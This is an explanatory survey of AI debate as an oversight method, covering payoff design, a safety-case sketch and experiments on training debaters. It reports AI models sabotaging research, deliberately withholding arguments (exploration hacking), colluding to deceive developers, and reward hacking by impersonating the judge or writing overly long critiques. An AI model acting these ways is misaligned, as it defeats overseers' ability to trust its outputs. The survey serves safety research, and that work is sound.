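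Training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal when the argument has *d* levels. With four levels, that is 625 debates in the first case and about 8 in the second. Claims that rest on many imprecise findings, such as that most studies support a drug, can be quite stable, but mathematical proofs often aren't, because one bad step can invalidate them. The paper suggests that formal proof-checking software might handle proofs separately.

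If Alice has only an unstable argument, she can lose even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones and so rejects hers. The paper treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, which is reasonable if the user can do without an answer. Its guarantees also concern averages over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. The results are theoretical, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

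### What a safety case would have to assume

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. They chose a low-stakes setting, where a few bad actions can't cause serious harm, because debate training would at best keep errors rare.

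The sketch assumes that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, and relies on prover-estimator debate for this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the work was done, notes in its post on the sketch that prover-estimator debate does not stop a debater from using one term in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination was meant to catch this, and UK AISI hopes that future protocols will combine it with prover-estimator debate.

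The sketch also assumes good human input. Random mistakes by judges should even out over training, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones. UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. A model that stands in for the human judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

The remaining assumption is that the debaters explore enough during training. If a debater never tries a strong counterargument, training can't reinforce it. A system might hold back in this way on purpose, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They want evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial reward, but they don't yet know how to get that evidence. They don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques.

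A reader of the post worried that the debaters, and perhaps the judge model too, would realize that the debate was a game set up by their human developers and cooperate to deceive them. One of the sketch's authors shared the worry but said exploration guarantees are meant to address it. A debater that deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned could have earned more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that the debaters have little left to gain from other strategies is some evidence that they aren't colluding. The sketch covers collusion with the judge in less detail, though the author thought the same approach could work in principle and that a much less capable judge might be unable to collude.

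This answer depends on the payoffs. When Alice and Bob each got 1.2 for mutual silence, exposing Bob would have lowered Alice's reward by 0.2, so a search for higher-reward strategies would not have flagged her silence. In a zero-sum debate, a debater loses reward by staying silent about a flaw that the judge would accept, and a developer can look for the missing reward without knowing why the debater gave it up. One proposed check is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. The author replied to the reader that nobody yet knows whether any of the proposed checks will work.

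## Can payoffs that are not zero-sum make debate better?

Two later proposals gave up zero-sum payoffs on purpose. Abram Demski did so in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* to stop a losing debater from arguing forever. Chen and colleagues did so in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* to get debaters to inform the judge instead of trying to beat each other.

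### A larger penalty for losing an argument

Like Kovařík, Demski treats debate as a way to find flaws that people miss. He calls an explanation of an argument's flaw a "defeater" and assumes that every bad argument has one that a person can understand. A debater might invent a false defeater that convinces the judge, but a false defeater is a bad argument, so it has a defeater too.

In Kovařík's game, one debater makes a proposal, then the two take turns arguing. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater that concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. Points add up over the debate, which stops at random or when neither side has more to say.

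Suppose a user asks how to spend $100. The first debater suggests a kitten. The second objects that the user may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office instead. The judge agrees. The first debater replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues avoid donuts. The judge agrees again, and the second debater concedes. Each debater finishes with a score of −1. Every successful attack lowers their combined score by 1, so the game isn't zero-sum.

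Demski added the larger penalty to deter a debater whose case has failed from continuing with false arguments. If the judge only picks a winner at the end, this debater has nothing to lose by continuing, because it may get the last word. Scoring every turn doesn't solve the problem if the penalty is only 1. For example, if the opponent can refute every false argument but the debate has a 10% chance of stopping first, a false argument is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average, while conceding is worth 0. With a penalty of 2, the false argument is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the debater does better to concede.

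But a true argument also incurs the penalty if a convincing lie defeats it. Ignoring later turns, an argument that a reply will defeat with probability *r* is worth 1 − *r* if the penalty is 1 and 1 − 2*r* if the penalty is 2. The table uses assumed values of *r*.

| Argument | *r* | Value with a penalty of 1 | Value with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, easy to refute | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
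| True, hard to defend | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| True, easy to defend | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

With a penalty of 1, the game is zero-sum and raising a true objection never lowers a debater's average payoff. If the penalty is 2, a debater does better to withhold a true objection whenever *r* is above one half. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this case in the comments, describing a debate in which the first debater lies and the second concedes because it expects another lie to defeat the truth. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". His scheme requires the chance of a successful false reply to stay below 50% in every case, which he called a high bar.

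### Myopic training and collusion

Another commenter objected that non-zero-sum payoffs may encourage debaters to collude. Demski replied that this concern "basically over-anthropomorphizes the training process". He had in mind myopic training, which reinforces each choice for its immediate result and so leads both players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He accepted that some other training methods might produce cooperation, and said designers would have to avoid them.

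Myopic training is a good remedy for mutual silence when a bonus for two good answers has turned debate into a prisoner's dilemma. But it would reinforce silence that is a debater's own best reply, as in Kovařík's example of the hard-to-explain flaw. Demski's own game has the same problem, because he suggested training each statement on the judge's reaction and the opponent's next statement, and that next statement triggers the 2-point penalty.

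It would also be hard to tell from a transcript whether such training had worked. If both debaters are honest, the first gives a good answer and the second concedes at once. The second debater also concedes at once if the first lies and the second doesn't risk objecting. Neither debate gives the debaters practice at refuting lies.

### Honesty in the zero-sum game

Shah argued that debate doesn't need the larger penalty. If every dishonest argument has a defeater, an honest debater can always rebut a lie. If the liar runs out of convincing replies before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word and wins. Honesty is then an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, however long the liar keeps trying.

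Alternatively, every argument, true or false, may have a convincing reply. In that case the game doesn't distinguish honest play from dishonest play, and Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could make honesty the only equilibrium. So the penalty doesn't make debate work in this case, and it is unnecessary when dishonest debaters eventually run out of convincing replies.

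Demski conceded that the benefit he had claimed required "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". He still thought it could be a problem if a losing debater persists, because a debater that is sure to lose a zero-sum game is no worse off for lying. Training might produce honest debaters anyway if lies are harder to find than true objections, but that is equally true with zero-sum payoffs.

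Kovařík had also seen a possible advantage in letting both debaters win by being honest. If researchers had a tool that detected lying inside an AI system, they could punish lying in both debaters, whereas he thought standard debate needed one side to lie. Shah replied that if both debaters answer at the same time, both should be honest. The 2018 proposal allows this because it lets both debaters give the same answer.

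The exchange also revealed a problem with the rules. Shah's argument assumes that a debater who rejects a claim has to say which part of it is false. Demski imagined a debater who argues that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked what is wrong with the opponent's proof that 2 + 2 is 4, this debater says it doesn't know and challenges the opponent to find the error in the argument for 5. Shah suggested making the debaters explore both arguments in parallel, which would double the work in a debate but leave the payoffs unchanged.

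### Debate as cheap talk

Chen and colleagues criticise zero-sum payoffs more directly. In their model, the debaters consider a question with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text contains an error, and each starts out favouring a different answer. They compare three kinds of debate that differ in the debaters' goals.

- In competitive debate, each debater's utility is the probability that the judge picks its side.
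- In consensus-seeking debate, both debaters' utility is the probability that they agree.
- In collaborative debate, each debater's utility is the amount by which its message reduces uncertainty about the true answer, given what the judge has already heard.

They treat competitive debate as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Cheap-talk games have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. Suppose 60% of texts contain an error, one debater always says there is an error, and the other always says there isn't. The judge learns nothing from them, so the best strategy is to always answer "error", which is wrong 40% of the time. Since the judge ignores both debaters, neither can gain by saying something more informative.

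The judge is then no better off than without a debate, and the paper proves that competitive debate can't guarantee anything better. The paper ranks collaborative debate at least as high as consensus-seeking debate, and both at least as high as competitive debate.

This ranking uses the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best for the other two. If it used the worst equilibrium for all three, consensus-seeking debate would lose its advantage, because two debaters who always agree on "error" also tell the judge nothing. Collaborative debate would keep its advantage as long as the debaters knew something the judge didn't, but only because the model assumes they want to share it, which a safety method can't assume.

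For competitive debate, the assumption that debaters can make any argument regardless of the truth matters even more than the choice of equilibrium. If both debaters also know the truth, a debater that is wrong can copy whatever would have won if it were right. It is then equally likely to win whether it is right or wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the verdict in any equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study arguments that the judge can verify. In their example, two rival economists must each submit four genuine historical cases, one choosing from 32 and the other from 8. If the judge ranks every possible set of four at random beforehand and favours the higher-ranked submission, the economist with more evidence wins about 99.8% of the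 time.

Designers would also struggle to reward debaters according to the collaborative utility, because they would need to know the true answer to measure how much a message reduces uncertainty about it. If they instead rewarded messages that the judge found helpful, both debaters would again gain from looking good together. Even the exact measure wouldn't require debaters to be honest. A debater that always states the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one to a judge who knows it does this, but it would mislead everyone else.

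### The error-detection experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate on RealMistake, a benchmark for finding errors in language models' responses. Their main test used 140 GPT-4 responses for each of three tasks: writing math problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. Two language models debated whether each response contained an error, and the judge was the same model as the first debater.

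They scored the verdicts by F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flagged responses that are faulty and recall *R* is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags. F2 gives more weight to recall. The table shows averages over the three tasks, multiplied by 100.

| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
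|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored between 2 and 57 points below the better single model. Collaborative debate beat the other two kinds for all six pairs, and beat the better single model for four of them. Its largest gain over a single model was about 4 points.

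These scores exaggerate the difference, because F2 rewards a judge for flagging nearly everything. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a judge that flagged all of them would score about 89, higher than any debate in the table.

The judge's verdicts on math problems can be calculated from the published scores. For GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, the judge flagged 135 of the 140 responses after collaborative debate and got 92 verdicts right. After competitive debate, it flagged 84 and got 81 right. Flagging every response would have given 87 correct verdicts. Collaborative debate did better, but its lead in correct verdicts was much smaller than its lead in F2 score (90 against 65). The lead in correct verdicts was larger for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, at 105 against 79.

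The protocols also differed in ways other than the debaters' aims. Competitive debaters argued every case from opposing sides, even when both models had initially given the same answer, while collaborative debaters skipped those cases. Letting competitive debaters skip them too raised their scores, but collaborative debate still did better for every pair. Collaborative debaters also had to quote evidence, state their confidence and name a weakness in their own case. Removing all three requirements lowered the average F2 for one pair only from 86.2 to 85.6, so they explain little of the gain.

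The models' different strengths mattered more. When both debaters were GPT-4o mini, collaborative debate averaged 80.9, below the 82.2 that one copy scored alone, and competitive debate averaged 61.2. Kovařík assumes that the debaters are copies of the same model, so his setting lacks the variety that helped collaborative debate.

Most importantly, Chen and colleagues only prompted the debaters and did not reward any model for winning or for informing the judge. The experiment therefore shows how language models behave when asked to compete or cooperate, whereas Kovařík's warning is about what they would learn to do for a reward. Chen and colleagues suggest training debaters on information gain as future work.

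### Does competition help the judge?

Other researchers have had better results with competitive debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* recounts that early experiments with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, while a later one found that debate helped with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported gains when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found more mixed results when the debaters did not have that advantage.

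A critic also needs to be able to tell the judge something useful. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about code and logic problems in which the judge could see all the relevant information. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference.

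Those debaters argued without further training, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, trained its debaters to win. One model played both Alice, who solved competition-style math problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest, so the total was fixed.

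Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the team rewarded correct answers directly. The improvement is small, but with Bob her accuracy also stayed near its peak. That stability matters more for tasks where nobody can check the answers, because developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

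Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments his critiques became very long, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting him to 150 words restored the balance but left him less room to explain subtle errors. The team thinks debaters will hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

The experiment also shows that a prompt may matter little once training starts. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Under the competitive reward, both versions of Bob ended up equally adversarial and prone to nitpicking. Results from prompting a debater to cooperate are therefore weak evidence about what cooperative payoffs would do.

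### Training debaters to cooperate

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical argument for cooperation. Its debaters don't know in advance how the judge will rule and have to learn from the verdicts. In one example, opposed debaters can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters share the goal of being right, so the example doesn't cover debaters that share some other goal.

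Its reason for blaming competition is also weak. In the example, the first verdict reveals the answer to one question. The debaters know the answers to all the others but can't predict which argument will persuade the judge, so the debater proposing answers loses half the time even with its best strategy. The paper counts a strategy as optimal if no other has a better worst case. A proposer that guessed at random on that one question forever would meet this standard, since it would also lose half the time. But a proposer that remembered the answer would meet it too, even in competition, and would make at most one mistake on that question.

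Cooperation doesn't protect debaters from a faulty judge either. Lechner and colleagues prove that, in some cases, cooperating debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge can make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts.

Researchers could test Kovařík's claim directly by training the same debaters once with a fixed total reward and once with a shared one, then comparing the judge's accuracy. No published experiment appears to have done this, and Lechner and colleagues call training with cooperating agents "yet underexplored".

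The closest test of such payoffs is a side experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved only slowly. Bob did learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when trained as a judge, so the difficulty seems to have been in persuading the judge.
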